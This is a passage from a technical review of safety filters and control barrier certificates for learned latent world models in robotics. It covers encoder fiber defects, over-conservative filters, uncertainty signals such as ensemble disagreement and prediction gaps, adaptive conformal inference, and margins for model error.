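where $\bar D$ is the largest defect over all reachable fibers and $\sigma$ is an allowance for errors in the latent model, which Lutkus and colleagues had already derived. The right-hand side is negative, so the theorem on its own only limits how unsafe the system can become. It becomes a proof of safety if the designer subtracts both margins from the barrier and confirms that the shifted barrier still satisfies its condition.

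In the two-variable system, a finite defect can still be too large to guarantee safety. With $x_1$ held at 0.5, no input, $c = 0$, $b = 1$, $\ell = 0.5$, and $x_2$ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8, the latent barrier stays at 0.5. If $a = 0.8$, $x_2$ never exceeds 0.8, so the defect measured from $x_2 = 0$ is 0.4 and true safety is at least 0.1. If $a = 0.1$, $x_2$ is still stable but climbs toward 5. The defect is then 2.5, and true safety falls toward −2 even though the latent barrier is still 0.5.

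For linear systems, whether the defect is finite depends on a form of *detectability*. A system is detectable through an encoder if every hidden component of its motion dies out by itself. Safety requires only a weaker condition, which Mootz and colleagues call *safety-detectability*: the hidden components that grow must have no effect on $h$. If a system is safety-detectable, every correctly calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin, under some boundedness conditions and leaving aside components that neither grow nor decay exponentially. If it is not, no continuous latent certificate exists. A different controller would not help, because two states with the same latent history receive the same inputs, and the difference between them evolves as if there were no control. For a known linear system, an engineer can check the condition with standard matrix calculations before training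 a controller or a barrier.

Sensor error causes a similar problem, but it is easier to reduce. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that passes every state compatible with the measurements through the encoder and evaluates the barrier at the worst resulting latent state. In simulation, a quadrotor with a hanging load passed through a gate without collision in all five attempts, compared with one of five when the filter used a single estimated state. In 4.1% of evaluations, a verdict of safe no longer held under the stricter check. Better sensors would shrink the set of compatible states and make the check less strict, but they would not shrink a fiber, which depends only on the encoder. The quadrotor result is empirical because the latent model's worst error was too large for the formal guarantee to apply.

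### Why training drops safety variables

Training often doesn't require an encoder to keep the information that safety depends on. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues distinguish information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

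Many recent world models predict the next latent state without reconstructing the image. An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state, so developers add a second training objective that keeps the latent states spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* proves that an encoder can satisfy both objectives perfectly while dropping every unstable component of a linear system and keeping only those that decay. The decaying components evolve independently of the dropped ones, so the model can predict them exactly, and rescaling them gives the required spread. The paper also proves that no controller can then stabilise the system from the latent state, because stabilisation requires every unstable component to be detectable from that state.

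Experiments show milder versions of this loss. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes an encoder trained on images of two balls, one of which the agent controls. The distance between two latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in the other ball's position and essentially none with the change in the controlled ball's position. The latent states were well spread out, so checking only their spread would have missed the problem.

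*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) tests whether latent distances reveal irreversible events, such as a cup tipping over. The score is the chance that a random irreversible step covers a larger latent distance than a random reversible one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard world model scored between 0.39 and 0.59 in four simulated environments. Hu's alternative trains the encoder on which states follow which in the logged data. Tipped cups never become upright again in that data, so the learned distance back to an upright cup is large, and the score rose to between 0.95 and 1.00. The test measures only distances, so the standard latent state may still contain the information in another form. The alternative needs irreversible events in its training data, and operators of real machines try to avoid such events.

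### Sixty cart-pole encoders

Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders to compare the fiber defect with latent-model error. Each encoder compressed a cart-pole's four state variables to two numbers. All learned to predict the latent dynamics and imitate an expert controller. Half also had a *safety-readout loss*, which penalised the encoder if a linear formula could not recover the cart's position from the latent state. The two variants used the same 40 recorded runs and 30 matched random seeds.

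The extra loss reduced the error in the recovered position from 14 to 0.6 centimetres, and the two variants imitated the expert equally well. The researchers then estimated how much of the track each encoder's certificate could cover after subtracting the margins for model error and the fiber defect. They call this region the safe corridor.

| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
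| Latent-model error, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-empty safe corridor | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Latent-model error did not distinguish the useful encoders from the useless ones. The two groups' error ranges overlapped, and the average error was somewhat higher for the useful group, so an engineer who chose the encoder with the lowest prediction error could easily have picked one that certifies nothing. The estimated defects of the two groups did not overlap. True safety runs from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its end, so a defect of 0.8 spans most of that range. Some encoders without the readout mapped a cart near the centre and a cart 1.5 metres away to almost the same latent state.

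The size of the corridor also depends on the constant $\alpha$ in the barrier condition, because a larger $\alpha$ reduces the margin for model error. The table uses $\alpha = 4$. With $\alpha = 1$, only three of the 30 encoders with the readout had a corridor, and with $\alpha = 8$ all 30 did. The encoders without the readout had none at any setting.

A controller can succeed even when the corridor is empty. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track in every test run. The exception, which had no safety readout, was included in the comparison of model errors but not in the corridor count. In its failed run, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier's value was still 0.26.

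The experiment has other limits. The encoders received the true physical state instead of images, and they learned from a controller that also used the full state. The researchers estimated the defect, the model error and the calibration from samples, so even a non-empty corridor is not a certificate. They did not build or test a safety filter. The defect seems useful for rejecting encoders at the design stage, but it has not yet been tried on a large image-based model.

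### Hidden temperature and hidden rice

Sometimes the sensors never record the missing variable, so no encoder could keep it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A colour camera cannot reliably show whether the wax is already too hot, a problem they call an *estimation gap*.

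A safety filter with both colour and thermal cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the colour camera, the filter failed to lift it 85% of the time. A simple classifier on the colour images still identified overheating with 87% accuracy, mostly because overheating was rare in the data. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much an observation reduces uncertainty about safety. By that measure, the colour images supplied 22% of the available information and the thermal images 80%.

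Another world model received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the thermal images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images contained no more information about temperature than before, and the filter intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than the one with the thermal camera. But the model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, so the filter's backup action now worked despite its imprecise timing.

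The second task involved a *prediction gap*, in which the camera shows a failure once it happens but gives no reliable warning beforehand. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made that mistake only once.

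Kim and colleagues corrected the optimism by lowering the predicted risk at which the filter stops the movement. They set this threshold from 50 recorded spills, aiming for a miss rate of about 12%. The threshold had to be 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. Both filters then let 14% of the full bottles spill, so the camera-only model's missing information led to needless interventions rather than extra spills. When the bottles were empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

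### Measuring needless refusals

A filter that stops a robot too often is also a problem, and operators may switch it off. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, estimate how much of this excess stopping comes from the representation. They label each recorded transition as safe or hazardous and group transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

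A filter that makes one decision per cell and must not accept any recorded hazard has to refuse every cell that contains one. The overlap is therefore the minimum share of safe transitions that such a filter must refuse. It can be computed from labelled transitions alone, without the true physical state that the fiber defect requires.

Their test used a simulated ball in a small maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity, and camera images that showed the block. The researchers compared three filters, each calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards. The first used the latent state of an ordinary world model, the second used a world model also trained with safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action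 was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| Latent state from | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 72% |

The ordinary world model retained almost no information about the block. Its training included a loss that *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* proposes as a remedy for lost information. This loss trains the model to reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states. In that paper, a linear controller balanced a simulated cart-pole in ten of ten trials with the loss and in none with standard training. The loss preserves information about whatever the actions can change, which includes the pole. The ball's actions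 cannot move the block, so the loss does little to make the encoder record it.

With no filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate safety encoder reduced the collision rate to about 7% without lowering the share of goals reached. Episodes with the other two filters had even fewer collisions, mainly because those filters stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals.

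The overlap is a harsh measure because a single hazard makes every safe transition in its cell count as overlapping, and the standard grouping put 96,000 transitions into 900 cells, an average of about 107 per cell. With twice as many cells, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and to 37% for the safety encoder, but the ranking stayed the same. The deployed filters could also distinguish cases within a cell, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The quality of the classifier matters too. A filter that read the full physical state had all the information but still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the safety encoder.

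The calibrated miss rate of 2% is an average over all hazards, and most of them involved walls, which the filters could infer from the ball's position. The filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, while the filter with the safety encoder accepted 3%. The calibration also used random actions from the log, so its guarantee does not extend to the actions a planner chooses.

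## Why a model's own confidence can miss its errors

A wrong model would do less harm if the safety filter became more cautious whenever the model's predictions went wrong. The filter can't compute the model error in advance, so it needs a substitute it can measure while the robot runs. Researchers have tried disagreement among several models, the value function's consistency with its own training target, and the gap between the predicted and observed latent states. Only the last directly compares the model's prediction with what happened next.

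### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same task and data from different random starting weights. Training pulls their predictions together where data are plentiful, but the predictions tend to spread out where data are missing. The spread is an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data. Randomness in the system itself causes a different kind of uncertainty, which more data would not remove.

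Seo and colleagues leave their world model as it is and train 5 to 10 smaller networks beside it. Each network takes the current latent state and action and predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian. To isolate the epistemic part, the researchers compute the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the predictions pooled together and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. For two one-dimensional predictions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the result is

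$$D = \log \frac{2}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\Delta^2 / 4\sigma^2\big)} .$$

The disagreement between the two networks is zero when their predicted means coincide, however noisy the predictions are, and it approaches 0.69 as the means separate. The formula does not include the real next state, so if both networks predict 5 and the state turns out to be 8, the disagreement is still zero.

The filter treats a transition as a failure if its disagreement exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Seo and colleagues compute the 95th percentile of disagreement within each held-out trajectory, then choose a value that about 95% of these percentiles stay below. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not bound missed errors, because the calibration set contains only familiar transitions. They acknowledge that predictions can also be biased in regions that count as familiar.

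The signal works well when the danger comes from unfamiliar actions. In one hardware test, a robot arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. With the disagreement filter, 8% of the replays failed, compared with 82% for a plain latent filter, even though the researchers had raised the plain filter's threshold to make it more cautious. But how well the signal works depends heavily on calibration. For a simulated car whose training data never entered the failure region, the value function computed with the calibrated threshold identified 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 43% for a threshold 0.3 higher.

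### Consistency of the value function

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a signal that needs no ensemble. Their filter, ACoFi, has a learned function $Q(z,u)$ that estimates the safety value of taking action $u$ in latent state $z$. The value $V(z)$ is the largest $Q$ over all actions. One step later, the encoder computes the new latent state $z'$ from a fresh observation, and the filter can evaluate the target that $Q$ should have matched:

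$$R = (1-\gamma)\,l(z) + \gamma \min\{\,l(z),\, V(z')\,\} .$$

With $\gamma$ just below 1, this is a slightly softened version of the reachability recursion. The score is $\max\{Q - R,\, 0\}$, so it is positive only when $Q$ overestimated the target. When the score is high, the filter requires a larger $Q$ to accept the next proposed action.

With $\gamma = 0.98$, a current margin $l$ of 0.5 and a $Q$ of 0.4, a learned value of 0.3 for the new state gives an $R$ of 0.304 and a score of 0.096. A learned value of 0.45 gives an $R$ of 0.451 and a score of zero, whether or not 0.45 is correct. The new observation affects the score only through $V$. When $Q$ and $V$ are trained on the same wrong dynamics, they can both be too high by similar amounts, so that their errors cancel.

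ACoFi improved on a fixed threshold in its own tests. On a simulated car with random changes to speed and steering at every step, it lowered the average number of unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 in runs of about 600. On a harder driving benchmark, the number fell from 140 per 1,000 steps to between 20 and 54, depending on the setting. The car reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with six without a filter. But Huriot and colleagues count a step as unsafe when the learned value is too low, so the count can miss the same errors as the filter. The random changes in the first test also averaged zero, so they were a milder test than a steady error in one direction.

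### The gap between prediction and observation

Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error after each step. The world model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$, the robot moves, and the encoder computes the latent state $z_t$ from the new observation. The error is the distance

$$e_t = \| z_t - \hat z_t \| .$$

From the errors so far, the filter computes a radius $q$. Before it accepts the next action, it searches all latent states within that radius of the new prediction for the lowest safety value:

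$$\bar V = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z) .$$

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.3, the filter intervenes when the value drops to 0.15, and the value falls by 0.1 per unit of latent distance in the worst direction. The lowest value within a radius of 1 is 0.2, so the filter allows the action. Within a radius of 2, the lowest value is 0.1, so the backup policy takes over.

This signal has limits too. It arrives only after the model has made an error, which may be too late if the first error causes the accident. The encoder is also a learned network and takes the prediction as one of its inputs, so $z_t$ is not a fully independent measurement. A hazard that leaves no trace in the latent state, like the overheating pan in front of a colour camera, produces no measurable error.

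### Adaptive conformal inference

ACoFi and the filter by Cao and Bansal both use *adaptive conformal inference* to turn past scores into a threshold or radius. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) developed this method from ordinary conformal prediction, which uses a fixed set of calibration data. If 80% of the calibration scores lie below some value, a new score has about an 80% chance of lying below it too. This holds if the old and new scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Successive states of a moving robot are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before.

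The adaptive version corrects itself as it runs. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and let $q_t$ be the value that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past scores stay below. If the new score exceeds $q_t$, the step is a miss and $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$. Otherwise $\mathrm{err}_t = 0$. After each step,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t) .$$

Both groups use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ in their main tests. With these values, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four steps without a miss cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 20%.

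The proof is short. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite, the next step can't be a miss, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, every step counts as a miss and pushes it back down. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, and summing the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\Big| \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha \Big| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T} .$$

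This bound needs no assumption about the data. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where prediction intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae stayed close to their target coverage through the 2008 crisis, while those from a version without the update did not. A larger $\lambda$ reacts faster to such changes but makes the radius fluctuate more. For $\lambda = 0.05$ and a starting value $\alpha_1$ of 0.2, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so after 100 steps the miss rate could still be as high as 37%.

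The theorem bounds how often misses occur, but not when they occur. If a car's only misses are on the last 10 of 100 steps before an obstacle, its miss rate is 10%, well below the target, but it may still crash.

A step without a miss shows that the observed latent state was within the radius, but it does not prove that the system is safe. $V$ is computed on the assumption that the system will keep moving as the model predicts. If the model has the wrong speed, $V$ can be too high at every state in the search region, including the correct one. ACoFi's theorem has the same limit because it bounds how often the *learned* value falls below a computed level. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

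Cao and Bansal also cap the radius at a value $q_{\max}$, because a very large region would include latent states that match no physical situation. With the cap, the simple proof no longer holds, because the radius can't become infinite and any error above $q_{\max}$ is a miss. To recover a guarantee, they choose $q_{\max}$ from calibration trajectories and assume that each new trajectory is exchangeable with them. The filter can violate this assumption when it intervenes, because the robot then makes recovery movements, which may be absent from the calibration set.

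If the assumption holds, the miss rate under the settings of their hardware experiment is at most 45% plus $17/T$, with a probability of at least 75%. This is a weak bound on prediction errors and does not directly limit accidents. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and offers no formal safety guarantee, so its value has to be judged from the experiments.

### A car on a slippery region

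In the first experiment, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle near a slippery region that multiplied its speed by 1.5. Cao and Bansal had trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories without this region. They compared their filter with a plain latent filter, the ensemble filter of Seo and colleagues, and ACoFi.

In the analysed run, the car entered the region at step 10. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A map of the disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the region. All the networks had learned the normal speed from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction.

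ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the region. According to the learned value function, the car was becoming safer as it approached the obstacle at one and a half times the expected speed, so the threshold did not adapt and the car collided. The plain filter also failed. However, the gap between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away in time.

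A single run shows how the signals can fail but not how often they do. The test is also especially hard for an ensemble because the model was accurate for its training conditions, which then changed. No amount of data from the original conditions would have revealed the change.

### Robot arms in simulation and on hardware

For a larger comparison, Cao and Bansal used a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. They first tested the filters with the trained model's own errors. They then added shifts, either by changing the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or by feeding it observations two or four steps old.

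A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. It replayed recorded movements under three conditions: ordinary throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and ordinary movements with observations delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second. Without a filter, 20 recordings in each condition failed and 20 succeeded. The arm replayed each recording with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A *rescue* is a run in which the filter prevents a recorded failure.

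| Signal used by the filter | Simulated arm, with shifts | Real arm, sudden jerk | Real arm, old observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain latent filter) | More failures than with the prediction gap | Few rescues | At most half as many rescues as with the prediction gap |
| Value consistency | More failures than with the prediction gap | Few rescues | At most half as many |
| Ensemble disagreement | Fewest failures, many incomplete runs | Many rescues | At most half as many |
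| Prediction gap | Most successes, some incomplete runs | Many rescues | Most rescues |

With the model's natural errors, the prediction-gap filter had the fewest failures on the simulated arm and a success rate similar to the other filters'. On the real arm, all four filters rescued a good share of the ordinary throws.

Under the shifts in simulation, the ensemble filter was the safest of the four. Its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold and handed control to the backup policy, and the arm often stalled until the run timed out. The filter with the prediction gap also had more incomplete runs under the shifts, because the arm's ordinary controller had never learned to resume the task after an intervention. Cao and Bansal defend these runs by arguing that a stalled arm can continue later, while a toppled vase is a permanent failure. By the same reasoning, the ensemble filter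 did better in this test, at least for an operator who can accept the lost work.

Tests on the real arm show more clearly what disagreement can detect. A sudden jerk is an unfamiliar action, and the ensemble filter caught it fairly reliably. But an old image looks like any other image in the training data. In the run that Cao and Bansal show for this condition, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold and ACoFi's score stayed low, although the model's error was high throughout. The prediction gap rose further as the dustpan tilted down, early enough for the backup policy to stop the throw.

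The hardware tests used only 20 recorded failures per condition, and the prediction gap led the next-best filter by at most ten runs. Replays also hide the ensemble filter's main weakness, because the arm follows a recording and cannot stall as it did in simulation. Searching for the worst latent state raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits within the robot's 67-millisecond cycle.

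### Latent rollouts that drift toward familiar states

The prediction gap can be measured only when a new observation arrives. A latent value function learns from imagined rollouts, in which the model runs on its own predictions instead of new observations, so designers have to rely on other signals, such as ensemble disagreement. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement still tracks the error in such rollouts for the recurrent state-space model, the latent dynamics model in the widely used Dreamer family of world models.

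The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and controlling three simulated bodies that run or hop. The researchers trained each model five times per task with different random seeds and added an ensemble of five predictors. For each trained model, they selected the ten starting states where the predictors disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most, then generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions. They then ran the same actions in the physics simulator and measured how far the resulting positions differed from the imagined ones.

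From familiar starts, the position error grew throughout the rollout while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar starts, the disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of the familiar starts, even though the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor effect*, in which the latent dynamics pull a rollout toward regions with plenty of training data. The ensemble's predictions agree there even though the real system is somewhere else.

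A one-variable example shows the same effect. Suppose the real system is $x \to 1.05\,x$, two ensemble members predict $0.88\,x$ and $0.92\,x$, and the rollout follows their average, $0.9\,x$. At $x = 1$, the members' predictions differ by 0.04. After 20 steps, the rollout's state has shrunk to 0.12 and the difference to 0.005. The real state is 2.65, so the error has grown to more than 2.5 while the disagreement has fallen by almost 90%.

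Models that directly predict physical states, such as joint positions and velocities, tend to fail more visibly. Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble of these models on a similar running task. From an unfamiliar start, its rollout became unstable, and disagreement within the ensemble was high as the error grew, which would have warned a monitor. The comparison relies on a few selected rollouts and a different implementation of the task, and they present the attractor pattern as an observation, not a definitive finding. They suspect the pattern comes from how this family of latent models learns, but they have not proved it or tested other families.

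The drift also inflated the predicted rewards. Over 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starts per trained model, they were systematically higher than those the simulator gave for the same actions. The states most familiar to a trained agent are mostly ones where it performs well, so a rollout that drifts toward them also drifts toward high reward. The same could happen to a safety value function if most of the logged states are safe, since imagined failures would then tend to turn into recoveries. Berger and colleagues did not measure safety values, but the car's "teleporting" out of an obstacle in Seo and colleagues' work is an error of this kind.

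*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a related failure in CARLA, a driving simulator. Information about obstacles faded as the model predicted further ahead, and the planner avoided obstacles only when given their true coordinates. Ensemble disagreement did not reveal this loss, scoring 0.52 as a test for whether an obstacle was present, where 0.5 is chance.

The filter of Seo and colleagues is partly protected against the attractor effect. It measures disagreement on each transition instead of checking whether the resulting latent state looks familiar. The reachability recursion keeps the worst margin along the whole path, so one flagged step gives an imagined path a negative value even if every later step looks normal. This should help with unfamiliar starts, where disagreement is high at first. But when Berger and colleagues used familiar starts, average disagreement never rose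 noticeably, so the filter might have no step to flag in such cases.

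## Adding a margin for model error

If engineers have a bound on the model error, they can shrink the certified set enough to account for it, and the calculation takes only a few lines. Finding a useful bound is much harder, because it must hold at every relevant state and still be small enough to leave a usable safe set.

### The size of the margin

Suppose $h$ satisfies the barrier condition on the model at rate $\alpha$, so that $\nabla h \cdot \hat f \ge -\alpha h$. Let the slope of $h$ be at most $L$, and let the real velocity differ from the model's by at most $e$. The error can lower the rate of change of $h$ by at most $Le$, so on the real system

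$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha h - Le \;=\; -\alpha\Big(h + \frac{Le}{\alpha}\Big) .$$

The bracket on the right changes at the same rate as $h$, so it satisfies the ordinary barrier condition and can't become negative. A system that starts with $h \ge 0$ therefore always keeps

$$h \ge -\frac{Le}{\alpha} .$$

With $L = 1$, $e = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the value of $h$ never falls below −0.05. Unlike Grönwall's bound, this bound does not grow with time. Once $h$ is negative, the barrier condition requires $h$ to increase under the model, and at −0.05 the required rate of increase is enough to cancel the largest possible error.

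To guarantee $h \ge 0$, the designer subtracts $m = Le/\alpha$ and runs the filter with $h - m$. On the model, the safe set shrinks to $h \ge m$. The real system may drift into the strip between 0 and $m$, but it can't go past 0. In terms of the original $h$, the filter now requires

$$\nabla h \cdot \hat f \;\ge\; -\alpha h + Le .$$

Under the model, $h$ must therefore increase at a rate of at least $Le$ at $h = 0$. The original certificate showed only that some input could stop $h$ from falling there, so the designer has to check again that an allowed input exists, both at the new boundary and throughout the strip.

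Lutkus and colleagues give an example in which two cars must stay at least 4.5 units apart. One car drives past at speed 1, and an unmodelled disturbance of the same speed pushes the controlled car. The barrier is the distance minus the required distance, so its slope is 1. With $\alpha = 2$ the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5. In simulation, the cars stayed more than 4.5 apart even though the disturbance always pushed the controlled car straight toward the other one. The new condition was easy to satisfy. By the paper's formula, the required input rises from 0.35 to 0.39, and the limit is 5.

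The braking cart fails the same check. Its model uses a brake strength of 1.1, but the real strength is 1. On the model, full braking keeps $h$ constant but can't make it rise. At speeds up to 1, $Le$ is at most 0.091, so with $\alpha = 4$ the formula gives a margin of 0.023. If the cart starts braking fully at speed 1 and $h = 0.023$, it is at position 0.423 and stops at 0.923, past the limit of 0.9. The formula fails because it relies on the filter being able to make $h$ rise after the cart crosses the new boundary, and the brakes are too weak for that.

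The designer can instead plan with weaker brakes. If the error bound allows any strength between 1.0 and 1.2, the barrier should use 1.0:

$$h = 0.9 - p - \frac{v^2}{2} .$$

In the model, full braking now raises $h$ at a rate of $0.1\,v$, which is exactly the rate at which the error can lower it. The boundary moves by 0.045 at speed 1 and by 0.011 at speed 0.5, so the margin is large only where the error has a large effect.

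### The margin in a latent space

When the barrier is a function of a latent state, the physical velocity error is the wrong quantity to bound. Lutkus and colleagues compare the same two routes to the next latent state as the transfer condition for Koopman models: a real step followed by encoding, and encoding followed by a model step. They compare the resulting states over a whole region instead of the derivatives at a single target. If the results never differ by more than $\gamma$ in that region, the two systems are *approximately conjugate*:

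$$\big\| E(f(x)) - f_z(E(x)) \big\| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region} .$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $f$ is the real system and $f_z$ is the latent model. A barrier with slope $L$ in the latent space keeps $h(E(x)) \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$ on the real system. In discrete time, $\alpha$ is at most 1, so the margin is never smaller than $L\gamma$.

Both $f$ and $f_z$ include the controller, so a new controller requires a new value of $\gamma$. The margin covers only the motion of the latent state, so if the encoder has dropped a variable that affects safety, the certificate needs a separate allowance for the fiber defect.

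The cost of a small latent error can be high. Lutkus and colleagues trained an encoder that compresses a cart-pole's four state variables to two, and certified stability with a *Lyapunov function*, a positive function that shrinks as the system approaches its target. The two routes differed by at most about 0.018. The function's slope was about 26, and on the model its value fell by at least 15% per step. The guarantee therefore only brings the value down to

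$$\frac{25.6 \times 0.0183}{0.15} \approx 3.1 ,$$

while the certified region ends at 6.7. When the researchers measured the effect of the error on the function directly, instead of multiplying two worst cases, the limit fell to 1.9. Simulated trajectories settled much closer to the target than either figure. The constants came from a grid of sampled states, and the paper presents the result as an illustration, not as a rigorous proof.

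### A margin that changes with the mismatch

A constant margin charges the system for the worst error even when the model is currently accurate. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, let the margin vary. They design a barrier for a simple system, such as a point mass, and transfer it to a more complex one, such as a quadrotor. A *simulation function* $V$ measures the mismatch between a state of the complex system and a state of the simple one. The transferred barrier is

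$$h_{\text{complex}}(x) = h_{\text{simple}}(\hat x) - \varphi(V) ,$$

where $\hat x$ is the simple system's best match for $x$, and $\varphi$ is a function that grows with the mismatch. The two systems can have different numbers of state variables. The mismatch must also shrink under control. If $\varphi$ is proportional to $V$ and there is no other error, it must shrink at a rate of at least $\alpha$.

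The method assumes that the harm from model error vanishes as $V$ approaches zero. A learned model with a constant bias violates this assumption because its predicted velocity is wrong even when the two states match. Such a model still needs a constant margin. The proof also wrongly assumes that the barrier condition holds for every input, when a control barrier function guarantees only that some input satisfies it. The varying margin is promising, but the published proof does not yet show that it guarantees safety.

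### Where the error bound comes from

Every margin above requires a bound on model error that holds in every state the real system reaches, including states that nobody has recorded. Data alone can't provide this bound, so each method adds an assumption.

A *Gaussian process* is a regression method that returns a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a width $\sigma(x)$, which grows with distance from the data. Its error bound has the form

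$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) .$$

To make this hold at every state, the engineer must assume an upper limit $B$ on the function's *norm*, a measure of how large and irregular the function is. Without measurement noise, $\beta$ equals $B$. Measurements can't confirm that $B$ is large enough, though they can show that it is too small. Suppose the model error is a bell-shaped bump of height 0.3 and width 0.1, centred at 0.5, and the engineer measures it only at 0 and 1. Both measurements are zero to five decimal places, so the process predicts no error anywhere. If the process uses the same width, the norm of the bump is 0.3. An engineer who assumed $B = 0.1$ would get a bound of 0.1 at the centre, a third of the true error. A common shortcut is to set $\beta$ to 2 or 3, which implicitly assumes such a limit.

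A Lipschitz constant $K$ for the model error limits how fast the error can change between recorded states. If the error is at most 0.01 at the recorded states, every state is within 0.05 of a recorded one, and $K = 2$, the error is at most $0.01 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.11$ everywhere, with 0.10 of that coming from the gaps between recorded states. Preciado (2026) points out in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* that limiting the slope of the neural network is not enough to obtain $K$, because the error also depends on how fast the real dynamics change. The steepest change in the data gives only a lower limit on $K$, so an estimate based on it can make the margin too small without warning. Abuduweili and Liu's estimates of curvature, which plays a similar role for derivatives, were sometimes too small.

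The number of grid points needed to close the gaps grows quickly with the number of state variables. Preciado estimates that a grid fine enough to check one of the paper's certificates needs about 250,000 points with two variables. With four, it would need about 240 billion if the ratio of margin to slope stayed the same.

A simpler method is to measure errors on held-out data and use a high percentile, such as the 99.5th, as the bound. This assumes that future states resemble the held-out ones, and even then about 0.5% of errors exceed the bound. At 50 steps per second, that is one every four seconds on average. The rate is higher if the filtered system visits badly predicted states more often than they appear in the held-out data. The percentile also doesn't limit how large these errors can be.

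Conformal prediction can bound the largest error along a whole trajectory. With 99 calibration trajectories, the largest error on a new trajectory does not exceed the largest calibration error with probability at least 99%, provided that all 100 trajectories are exchangeable. A probability of 99.9% requires 999 calibration trajectories. If the filter or a change in the environment breaks this exchangeability, the guarantee no longer applies, and adjusting the threshold at run time helps only after an error has occurred.

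A bound can also be valid but too large. In the pendulum experiment by Wang, Borquez and Bansal, a single bound that covered the worst region left the safe set empty. Engineers then have an incentive to replace the worst-case bound with a percentile or an estimate, which gives up the guarantee.

### Safe flights without a certificate

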